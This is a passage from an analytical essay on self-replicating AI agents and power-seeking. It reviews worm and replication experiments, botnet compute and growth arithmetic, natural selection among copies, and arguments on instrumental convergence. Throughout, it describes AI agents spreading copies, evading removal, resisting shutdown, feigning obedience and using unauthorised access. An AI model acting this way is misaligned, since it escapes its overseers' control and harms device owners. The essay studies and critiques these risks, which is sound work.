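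Zhou and Freeman acknowledged these limits. They called their results an upper bound because the devices required no login, and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Much of the dispute is therefore about how to present the work. A warning that small models "may be months away" from spreading across smart ovens sounds alarming compared with a test that relied on a large model running elsewhere.

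Kurtzer's complaint about the instructions matters less if a criminal supplies the motive. Other experiments cover some of the steps that Anthropic left out. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm broke into their targets, and the Toronto researchers showed separately that their worm could install its own model on a machine it had taken over. Nobody has shown a model breaking into devices as weak as television boxes, installing itself across them and directing the next attack from there. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school took a middle position, calling the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

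### What a botnet of two million devices could run

A worm on household devices would make up for their weak hardware by infecting many of them. Kimwolf, a botnet without AI, infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman calculated that two million such devices could run 133,000 copies of the model, one on each group of 15 devices, and produce 80,000 tokens a second, the same output as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs.

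The number of copies is right, since two million divided by 15 is about 133,000. But at the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second, those copies would produce only about 52,000 tokens a second. To reach 80,000, each group would have to run at 0.6 tokens a second, about 50% faster than the boxes in the experiment. If 80,000 tokens a second is equivalent to 40 H100s, 52,000 is equivalent to 26.

Even 26 may be too high. The 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, while most infected boxes would be in different homes with slower connections between them. Also, not every device in a botnet is a television box with 4 gigabytes of memory. Whichever total is right, one of the largest botnets of its kind would have about as much computing power as a few racks in a data centre. It could run many slow copies, but not a leading model at any useful speed.

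This computing power is worth little. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that implies a current rental price of roughly $17,000 a year for an H100. At that price, the botnet's AI computing would be worth about $430,000 to $670,000 a year, or 22 to 33 cents per device. Botnet operators already have other uses for infected machines. The x47.c botnet, for instance, can steal passwords and flood websites with traffic.

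### The growth arithmetic

How fast copies could multiply depends on how often attempts to copy succeed and how long each attempt takes. Suppose every copy makes one attempt per round to create another, and a share *p* of those attempts succeeds. The number of copies is then multiplied by 1 + *p* each round, so one copy becomes (1 + *p*)ⁿ copies after *n* rounds. The table applies this formula to three of the success rates from Palisade's experiment, calculated without refusals, and to a much lower rate for comparison.

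| Success rate per round | Basis for the rate | Copies after 16 rounds | Rounds needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 installing a Qwen model | About 13,300 | 1.2 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B copying its own weights | 96 | 2.4 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copying its own weights | 16 | 4.0 |
| 1% | Assumed | 1.2 | 70 |

Palisade's public simulator gives an upper bound of about 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The formula produces nearly the same number with an 81% success rate and 45-minute rounds, but the result depends heavily on the length of a round. Air and colleagues say a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. Over 12 hours, one-hour rounds would yield about 1,200 copies, and half-hour rounds about 1.5 million.

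The 81% rate is also the wrong one to compound, because the copies that Claude Opus 4.6 installed ran on a weaker Qwen model. If one Claude agent kept installing Qwen copies at that rate, and each Qwen copy made others at a rate of 19%, there would be about 65 Qwen copies after 16 rounds. That would still be a problem, but it is less than a hundredth of 13,300.

All these rates come from machines that the researchers chose and made vulnerable. If only one machine in 80 were suitable, an agent that succeeded on 81% of the suitable ones would succeed in about 1% of all its attempts. In practice the agent could dismiss many unsuitable machines quickly, so those failures would not each take a full round. The scarcity of targets still greatly slows growth, but Palisade's simulator leaves it out.

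People will also find and remove some copies. If they remove a share *d* of the copies in each round, the total is multiplied by 1 + *p* − *d*, so it grows only if *p* is greater than *d*. Epidemiologists express the same condition with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes. Here it is *p* divided by *d*, and the copies die out if it stays below one. With a success rate of 33%, removing 20% of copies per round would leave a single copy with about seven descendants after 16 rounds, counting itself, instead of 96. Removing 40% would shrink a population of 1,000 to about 310 over the same period.

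Copies can keep spreading despite a low success rate if people are slow to remove them. For example, each copy might try to replicate every 45 minutes and succeed 1% of the time. If the average copy survived for ten days, the time Palisade cites for detecting an intrusion, people would remove only about 0.3% of copies every 45 minutes, and the number of copies would double about every three days. If the average copy survived for less than about three days, the number would fall. Ten days is probably too long, but the calculation shows that finding copies quickly can matter as much as preventing them.

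The formula assumes that growth speeds up as copies accumulate, which did not happen in the Toronto runs. The worm added a copy about every eight hours on average. Its growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as few machines were left and those were the hardest to compromise. With only 33 machines on the network, extra copies soon had little to attack, so these runs don't show whether growth would accelerate on a larger network.

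Zhou and Freeman expect a household worm's numbers to double every few days, which they call slow. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would still become 131,000 in 51 days if nobody removed any and suitable devices remained easy to find. A botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about that many copies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a swarm could be capable of such a takeover within 6 to 12 months. His forecast concerns future agents, and his company's experiments with television boxes provide little support for it.

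### Hardware, patches and rent

The most obvious limit is the supply of suitable hardware. Guan and colleagues note that GPUs of the classes they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years, but most of them are in cloud data centres, research clusters and company networks with professional staff. If 1% of a million such machines were reachable and vulnerable, a worm would have 10,000 targets and would exhaust them quickly at the widely reported growth rates. There are far more household devices, but they are much less powerful, as the television boxes showed.

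Patching reduces the number of targets further, though it works less well against an agent than against a traditional worm. WannaCry relied on one flaw, and a patch for it had been available for months. The Toronto worm can look for another way in when one is closed, and it can use flaws that became public after its model was trained. The researchers tested this on three additional machines with flaws published in April and May 2026. Given public information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Installing patches within days would still remove many of its options, but owners who take months would be exposed to each newly published flaw.

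Large transfers could also expose a household worm, since it would send several gigabytes between devices that don't normally communicate. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect such transfers, and Zhou and Freeman suggest that providers could quarantine infected customers. 华尔街见闻 mentions a British law that bans manufacturers from using weak default passwords on smart devices, which would lower a worm's success rate.

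An agent could avoid break-ins by renting its hardware, but it would have to earn the rent. Patel argues that compute will become more expensive as AI improves, because better models can earn more on the same hardware. He estimates that if a model on one H100 could do the work of a software engineer, that GPU should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. He was writing about the market in general, but if he is right, a rogue copy would have to outbid firms that earn that much from the same machine.

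A rogue copy would also have to compete with those firms for customers. A lawful company can use the best hosted models, sign contracts, build a reputation and run its hardware at full capacity. The copy would probably run on a weaker open-weight model and would have to conceal what it was. The company could offer better work at a lower price, leaving the copy with high costs and low income. A group of 15 television boxes would do worse still, because it could produce only about 34,000 tokens a day. At an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, that would earn around three cents.

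A worm that runs on stolen machines has no server bills, and Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero. A copy also doesn't have to sell lawful services, because it can make money from fraud and extortion without undercutting a competitor. The argument from competition is therefore much weaker against copies that steal than against those that try to run as businesses.

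Stealing compute costs the machine's owner money, which gives the owner a reason to look for the intruder. Someone who loses the use of a GPU that rents for $17,000 a year may notice, and would have far more reason to watch it if the rent rose to $250,000. Higher prices would also make stealing compute more rewarding. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and the answer may differ between a data centre with a security team and a university department without one.

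The trade-off is almost the opposite on household devices. A copy on a television box gains very little, but the device's owner may never notice it and the manufacturer may never issue a patch. Copies could therefore persist there for a long time with a success rate too low to sustain them in a well-run company. This is presumably why Anthropic, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), recommends making systems harder to infect and preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

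## Why might a population of copies become hard to predict?

If copies of an agent survived for months, the ones that spread fastest would gradually outnumber the rest, whether or not anyone wanted them to. This natural selection could leave a population that behaves quite differently from the original agent, even if someone had tested the original carefully.

### A small advantage, compounded

In a hypothetical population, ordinary copies double every five days. One copy in a hundred has a useful change, such as better instructions for installing a model, and its descendants double every four days. Every 20 days, the ordinary copies multiply by 16 and the changed ones by 32, so the ratio of changed to ordinary copies doubles. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 32 to 99 after 100 days, when the changed copies make up about 24% of the population.

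| Day | Share of a variant that doubles every 4 days | Share of a variant that doubles every 4.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 2% |
| 100 | 24% | 5% |
| 150 | 65% | 9% |
| 200 | 91% | 18% |

These shares depend on the difference between the growth rates, not on the size of the population, so the example does not require unlimited growth. Without limits, 100 copies would become about 137 million in 100 days, far more than the available hardware could run. If people removed both kinds at the same rate, quickly enough to keep the total steady, the shares would still change as in the table. If a shortage of machines slowed the growth of both kinds, the shares would change more slowly.

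In practice, defenders would find some copies more easily than others. The faster variant might be easier to find, perhaps because it caused more network traffic, and if defenders removed an extra 3.4% of it each day, its advantage would disappear. But removing copies this way would also favour those that were hardest to find, so defenders could end up with a smaller population that hides better.

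Chance also matters while a variant is rare. Suppose each copy has a 33% chance of making another in a round and a 20% chance of removal. The population would grow on average, yet a variant that began as a single copy would die out about half the time. Even someone who knew every growth rate exactly couldn't predict which new variants would survive their first few rounds.

### Hendrycks's argument, premise by premise

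Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to AI in general, including the systems that companies build and sell. The argument has two premises:

- Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them propagate, often at others' expense. Such behaviour requires no malice or awareness. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

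To support the first premise, Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, as AI agents would because users adapt them to different jobs. Later versions must resemble earlier ones, which they do when developers copy, edit or imitate existing systems. And some variants must spread more than others, as happens when customers prefer one product to another.

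The argument that agents would become selfish is that selfish traits would help them spread. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it should do better whenever breaking the law would help. An agent that is awkward to switch off will tend to stay in use longer. An agent might also spread by seeming useful without being so, if its owner can't tell the difference.

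Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general description of how traits change in a population, to show that none of this depends on genes. If *z* is the amount of a trait an agent has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves and a bar marks an average, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term is the average change in the trait during copying, weighted by the number of copies. In the example with two variants, copying is exact, so this second term is zero and the covariance alone raises the faster variant's share from 1% to 1.98% in the first 20 days.

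The equation works for any trait, helpful or harmful, so it can't establish that selfish agents leave more copies. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) similarly criticises Hendrycks's paper for reaching an extreme conclusion without a formal model, even though evolutionary biology and economics have many. The criticism is fair, because although the paper's examples about law-breaking and off-switches are plausible, a model would also have to include the customers, courts and engineers who might discourage such behaviour.

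Hendrycks also expects AI generations to pass so quickly that millions or billions could fit into a human lifetime. The copies that researchers have timed are slower. Palisade's chain across four countries took 50 minutes per copy, a pace that would fit about 840,000 generations into an 80-year lifetime. Stanciuc reports a day or more per copy for a household worm, which would allow fewer than 30,000. Future systems that edit their own code could be much faster. But selection doesn't require millions of generations, since the faster variant in the example reaches half the population after about 33 doublings.

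### Who controls the copying

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing. AI companies similarly decide which models to release, copy and withdraw. As long as people control those decisions, an agent that defied its users would normally fail commercially.

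Competition could still push companies towards riskier systems, and Hendrycks argues that it already has. The chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas modern models learn in ways that their developers don't fully understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer under fierce competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe airlines. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its workings are less clear. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal machines.

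An agent that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary argument but, as they acknowledge, is little help to a company whose agent became deceptive for some other reason.

The two sides largely agree about copies that nobody supervises. Boudry and Friederich describe such systems as "going feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they write, the result would be highly undesirable for the reasons Hendrycks gives. Hendrycks's argument is therefore stronger for the runaway copies described in the previous sections than for products on the market. Boudry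 and Friederich add that copies must also vary in order to evolve. Most computer viruses have no source of variation, so they spread but don't evolve.

### Where the differences would come from

Copying an agent's weights normally produces an identical file, and software can check that every bit matches. In the laboratory test by Palisade Research, each compromised machine received the same weights, harness and prompt. Two copies may still act differently, because a language model's output is usually partly random. But if one copy finds a better method by chance and doesn't record it, its descendants start without it.

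Lasting differences between copies must come from changed instructions, notes, fine-tuning (further training that alters the weights) or a switch to another model. Fine-tuning generally needs more memory and computing power than running a model, so a group of television boxes would be unable to do it. Notes need almost no memory or computing power, and the evidence for their effect is the strongest. Zhou and Freeman found that notes passed from one generation to the next raised the rate of successful deployment from 45% to as much as 84%.

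If those rates applied to whole copies, copies with notes would multiply by 1.84 each round and copies without them by 1.45. Copies with notes would then grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 19 rounds. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because 84% is the best result and deployment is only one step in spreading. But the difference in ability has been measured, and one generation can pass it to the next.

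Notes also differ from genetic mutations, which arise whether or not they will help. An agent writes a note after seeing what worked, so its descendants inherit something it learned. But suppose a copy writes an excellent guide to installing a model on a cheap device and adds that messages from the device's owner are a waste of time. The bad advice would spread with the guide, even though it didn't help the copies multiply. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral or harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

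Unrelated copies could share notes, and OpenAI's agents have already coordinated in a test without anyone planning it. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when improvements pass freely between lines of descent, because success no longer depends on ancestry. But sharing would also let a useful trick reach the whole population sooner, so the copies' next moves might be no easier to predict.

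### Agents made of text

The text-based agents that *Personality self-replicators* describes could vary much more easily, because their instructions and memory are as easy to rewrite as to copy. An agent can also keep its memory and switch to a new model when a better or cheaper one appears or a provider closes its account.

A developer can examine a model before release, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on whatever it has written in its memory, which makes testing much harder. The same instructions may affect different models differently. For example, GPT-5.4 refused Palisade's task far more often than Qwen3.6-27B did, so an agent that moved from GPT-5.4 to Qwen3.6-27B would refuse far less often, even if its instructions and memory stayed the same.

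Natural selection among such agents would depend on what keeps them running. In the Automaton project, agents must pay for their own compute, so their survival depends on income. Suppose starting a new copy costs $50. An agent that clears $1 a day after paying for its compute needs 50 days to afford a copy, while one that clears $2 needs 25. The second agent can copy itself twice as fast whether it earns the extra dollar by writing good software, as its owner may hope, or by overcharging customers or taking deposits for work it never delivers.

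One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* is more hopeful, arguing that fraud and theft make up a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, so most self-replicating agents might be ones that people are glad to do business with. Natural selection can reward good service, but it works best where customers can identify a seller and punish a cheat. An agent that changes its name and model whenever it gets into trouble would escape much of that punishment.

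A text agent would be harder to shut down if it ran on a system outside anyone's direct control. *Personality self-replicators* says that Moltbunker, a project that might offer such a system, is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could plausibly appear within about a year.

### A forecast that has come due

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* gives dates for when such a population might appear. It is an alternative to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, and its stated purpose is to start a debate. In the story, developers in early 2026 create the first model that can replicate without human control. About six months later, somebody releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model, and people send out copies, many with starting funds in cryptocurrency. By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue agents are running.

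The scenario gives 70% of them the goal of making money, 20% cyberwarfare, 7% a mixture of other aims and 3% destruction. Natural selection partly explains this split, since the money-makers start with more resources and can put more of their effort into growth, while governments focus on shutting down the most destructive agents. Then, in early 2027, a much stronger model leaks and quickly replaces most of the existing population. A forecaster who had carefully studied the November agents would therefore know little about their replacements.

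The scenario was more accurate about agents' ability to replicate than about their numbers. Agents replicated in simplified experiments during 2026, but no public evidence up to early December comes close to showing 100,000 rogue agents.

The figure of 100,000 copies by the end of November is implausible because there seems to be no first population that can find enough suitable machines and survive on them. The predicted growth rate is plausible. A single copy in July would have needed about 17 doublings to reach that figure, or one every nine days, and Anthropic's researchers expect a household worm to double faster than that.

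Hidden copies would be hard to count, so a lack of reports can't prove that none exist. A few hundred on neglected machines might well escape notice, but 100,000 would be much harder to hide. If each copy used one H100, renting the hardware would cost about $1.7 billion a year at current prices. If each ran on 15 television boxes, they would need 1.5 million boxes, and researchers noticed Kimwolf, a botnet of roughly that size.

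The answer also depends on what counts as rogue. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* includes agents that people launched deliberately and that still send their earnings back to those people, provided nobody can control the agents any longer. METR's definition would exclude those that run with the knowledge and permission of the people responsible for them. Anyone counting under the broader definition would have to distinguish agents that nobody can stop from agents whose owners haven't tried to stop them, and an outsider who sees only network traffic or payments may be unable to do so.

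## Why would an AI agent gather power?

Natural selection can favour copies that gather resources, but only once many copies exist. An older argument applies to a single agent. If money, compute and access help with almost any task, a capable agent has a reason to get them even when its goal is harmless.

### A chess robot's reasons

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's example in a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Copies on other machines could keep playing if the first robot broke down. The robot also needs compute to choose its moves, and *Rational agents have universal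 drives* (2013) adds that money would buy it chess books and lessons. Although nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving or getting rich, Omohundro thought that, without careful design, it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five means that would serve many goals: staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a cleverer chess robot would not necessarily care more about people. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

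1. An agent has a final goal and chooses actions that it expects to advance that goal.
2. Some means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would advance a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. A highly intelligent agent will therefore probably pursue those means, even if nobody built it to value them.
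5. People hold resources that the agent could use and may be able to switch it off, so it has reasons to act against them unless its goals or circumstances give it stronger reasons not to.

Bostrom's argument that AI agents would gather power has conditions that summaries often leave out. An agent may do better without more intelligence or technology, because both use up resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expects unlimited resource-gathering mainly from a superintelligent agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals. Agents that lack easy ways to gain resources, or that compete with equals, may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. The agents of 2026 are much closer to that position, so under his argument they have a far weaker reason to gather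 resources without limit.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on superintelligence, compares means that are useful for many goals to fuel. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for petrol. The comparison explains how someone could predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. But it doesn't show that an agent would gather more than it needs or try to control the supply, since most drivers leave once the tank is full.

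### The theorem and its smallest case

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of the argument into mathematics using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action that leads, sometimes by chance, to another state. A reward function gives every state a number for how good it is. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. The discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count. At 0 the agent looks only one step ahead, while near 1 the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

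In a simple example, an agent can take one action that leads to outcome A or another that leads to a fork, where it can choose B, C or D. It stays in the outcome it reaches and collects that outcome's reward at every step. The agent values future rewards enough that the extra step through the fork doesn't affect its choice. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

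Ties have zero probability, so exactly one of the four outcomes is best. Nothing distinguishes the outcomes in advance, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The agent should go to A only if A is best, and therefore

P(the fork is the better choice) = P(B, C or D is best) = 3/4.

With *n* outcomes beyond the fork, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 99 outcomes would raise it to 99%. If A is shutdown and the other outcomes are things the agent can do while running, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of these randomly drawn reward functions.

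The theorem doesn't need random draws. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, and assign them to the outcomes in all 24 possible orders. A receives the 10 in six of them, and B, C or D receives it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other. They prove this, under certain conditions, for larger worlds in which one set of options contains a copy of the other. In the video game Pac-Man, capture by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive over the long run, although few resemble the game's real scoring.

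Power, in this theory, is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues measure it as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V** is the highest total reward the agent can earn from state *s*, with later rewards discounted, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step. If each reward in the smallest case is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The fork has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

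The action that leads to more power isn't always the better one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. A simple world with three final outcomes can produce the same numbers. One road can lead to any of the three, but reaches two of them by a detour, while another road goes straight to those two. An agent that dislikes even a small delay takes the first road only if the third outcome is the best.

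The proofs also don't show that agents will take resources from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture this for agents that care about the distant future, and write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others. In the smallest case, the agent is alone, so it can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, begins with the qualities that would make an agent useful. The systems in question outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or business strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power would allow them to do. Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

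1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with serious effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
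5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the original figure subjective and highly unstable. It is unstable partly because it is the product of six probabilities, so a modest change in each can double the total. If all six premises were equally probable, raising each from about 61% to about 68% would raise the total from 5% to 10%.

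Both estimates predate the AI agents that companies now sell. Those agents' commercial success supports the premise about incentives, but it gives much less support to the premises about unintended power-seeking, which rely on instrumental convergence. The fifth premise also needs an explanation of how an agent with resources could come to control people.

Carlsmith thinks power-seeking would be worse than an ordinary technical failure because the system would work against the people trying to repair the damage, whereas something like nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the effort. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, explains why such a system might never stop seeking power, since more money, for example, usually helps an agent achieve its goal more fully. He guesses, however, that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some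 of the argument and partly because he expects people to reduce the risk.

### Developers do not draw goals at random

The 3/4 result gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers train an agent for a purpose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a man who meets an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 possible arrangements of those values, 18 make a crime his most attractive choice, the same proportion as in the smallest case. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his character came from his genes and upbringing. Adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous either.

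Thorstad also imagines "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offered 12 final outcomes and the rest of the world four, randomly drawn rewards would favour Dreamland 75% of the time. By this reasoning, developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could answer that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, but then we could infer little from the number of states about the agent's choices, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

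Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training does produce unintended behaviour. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of tomato plants it could see that needed water learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and then caused deforestation in new surroundings.

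Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks none comes close to making an agent willing to disempower humanity. He expects the errors to shrink as systems learn from wider experience. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a plan the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used to illustrate the danger of badly specified goals.

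This exchange shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan, which answers the older worry that a machine would take every instruction literally. But it is weak evidence about what an agent would do after extensive training on difficult tasks, because giving the right answer is easier than acting on it. As Thorstad notes, a system with the goal of disempowering people would also have a reason to hide it.

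The objection is right that 3/4 can't be taken as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown, but it doesn't establish that training will produce safe goals. Experiments are needed to answer that question.

### Power can cost more than it is worth

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his aims, yet he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power would be useful to many agents therefore doesn't show that they would pursue it, let alone that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

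One reply is that costs fall as agents become more capable. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, extra resources could become so cheap that even a tiny benefit would justify collecting them. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume low costs is to assume something about the agent's goals. This is only partly right, because a more capable agent may need less time and money to set up a server, whatever its goals. But whether it also counts the harm to the server's owner as a cost depends on its goals.

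Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random, and asks which choices they would favour. Neither action has an advantage in a single choice between two, but a series of choices can favour some actions over others. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of four others on later days. Today's prize has a 1/5 chance of being its favourite, so the agent would wait 80% of the time. Overall, Gallow finds that random desires tend to favour keeping later choices open, not leaving things to chance and, in many decisions, preserving current desires.

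He finds no general tendency to survive or gather resources. Keeping choices open can mean risking destruction. In one of his examples, an agent can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires would probably play, because so many of its possible plans begin that way.

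A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that the game is artificial, and that outside it, being destroyed usually ends an agent's choices while money usually adds to them. This seems right for many practical situations, but the argument then depends on facts about those situations and no longer follows from rationality alone. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

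### Trained agents are not optimal

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies, but no agent on sale is optimal. They acknowledge that even learned policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal in complicated settings, and that agents can observe only part of the situation in most real tasks. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over, partly because researchers keep trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal.

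The smallest case gives this reply some support. An agent that picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, or among all four if none is, still ends up in B, C or D 75% of the time, because randomly drawn rewards give no outcome an advantage. So an agent can fall well short of the optimum and still have the tendency.

However, a trained agent may not choose among outcomes in this way. Developers use rewards to adjust a model's weights, and the resulting agent need not treat reward as its goal. It may have learned habits that worked during training without comparing long-term futures. Thorstad notes that many arguments for power-seeking assume that an agent has goals and optimises them, which may not describe real systems well.

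### A short task needs little power

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over a data centre first would only delay the milk. The theorem fits this intuition in the extreme case of an agent that looks only one step ahead. If the fork had a random reward of its own, this agent would compare that reward with A's and choose each action half the time, however many outcomes lay beyond the fork.

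Bostrom's reply gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, because each check slightly raises its confidence that it has succeeded. It could continue indefinitely if checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

Even a small penalty for each check would stop an agent from rechecking its work indefinitely. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1% and each check removes 99% of the remaining risk. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.99 percentage points, while the second adds only about 0.01. If the penalty for each check is 0.1% of the value of the finished batch, the agent should check only once. Developers can create such a penalty by making saving time and compute part of the agent's goal, though training may not instil that goal reliably.

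Customers want agents for more than short tasks. An agent with a general aim, such as saving its user money or running a company, has no obvious finishing point. Limits on time, budget and access can still reduce what such an agent would gain from power, but they may also make the agent less useful to its owner.

### Power as a by-product of finishing the job

An agent could also take access it shouldn't have without any lasting goal, because its training rewarded results regardless of how it got them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. If the grader checks only whether a program works, an agent that used somebody else's password to get it working scores as well as one that stayed within its permissions.

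Training can make an agent use unauthorised access more often even if nobody rewards the access itself and the agent has no plan beyond its current task. Suppose an agent uses unauthorised access in 5% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If each round of training makes the agent imitate its successes in proportion to how often they occur, the odds of unauthorised access rise by a factor of 1.8 per round. After five rounds, the agent uses it in about half of its attempts.

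A better grader could reverse the trend. If it marked every case of unauthorised access it detected as a failure, it would have to detect more than 44% of all cases before such access became less successful than the alternative. It might also teach the agent to prefer the kinds of access that are hardest to detect.

One of Thorstad's examples comes close to showing this process, with keys as the resource. An agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful during training, and the agent kept gathering them when they no longer helped. This was a simple agent in a small game, so it shows that such a habit can form, but not how often it would form in a modern language model.

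The objection that developers don't choose goals at random doesn't apply to this explanation, which attributes the behaviour to the training they did choose. The explanation also allows that training could prevent the behaviour. Bales suggests that rewards could teach systems firm limits on the means they use, but graders would have to reward restraint even when breaking a rule would have finished the job.

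An agent's behaviour can help show whether it gathers power out of habit or for a long-term goal. If the habit is a by-product of task training, the agent should seek access mainly when it meets an obstacle, and should have little use for that access once the task is over. An agent that sought power for a long-term goal would have reason to keep its access, save resources between tasks and hide both. The two are harder to tell apart when a task lasts for months, because an agent that is only trying to finish may also keep passwords, reserve compute and resist interruptions. Even an agent acting out of habit could do serious damage if it had access to a bank or a power grid.

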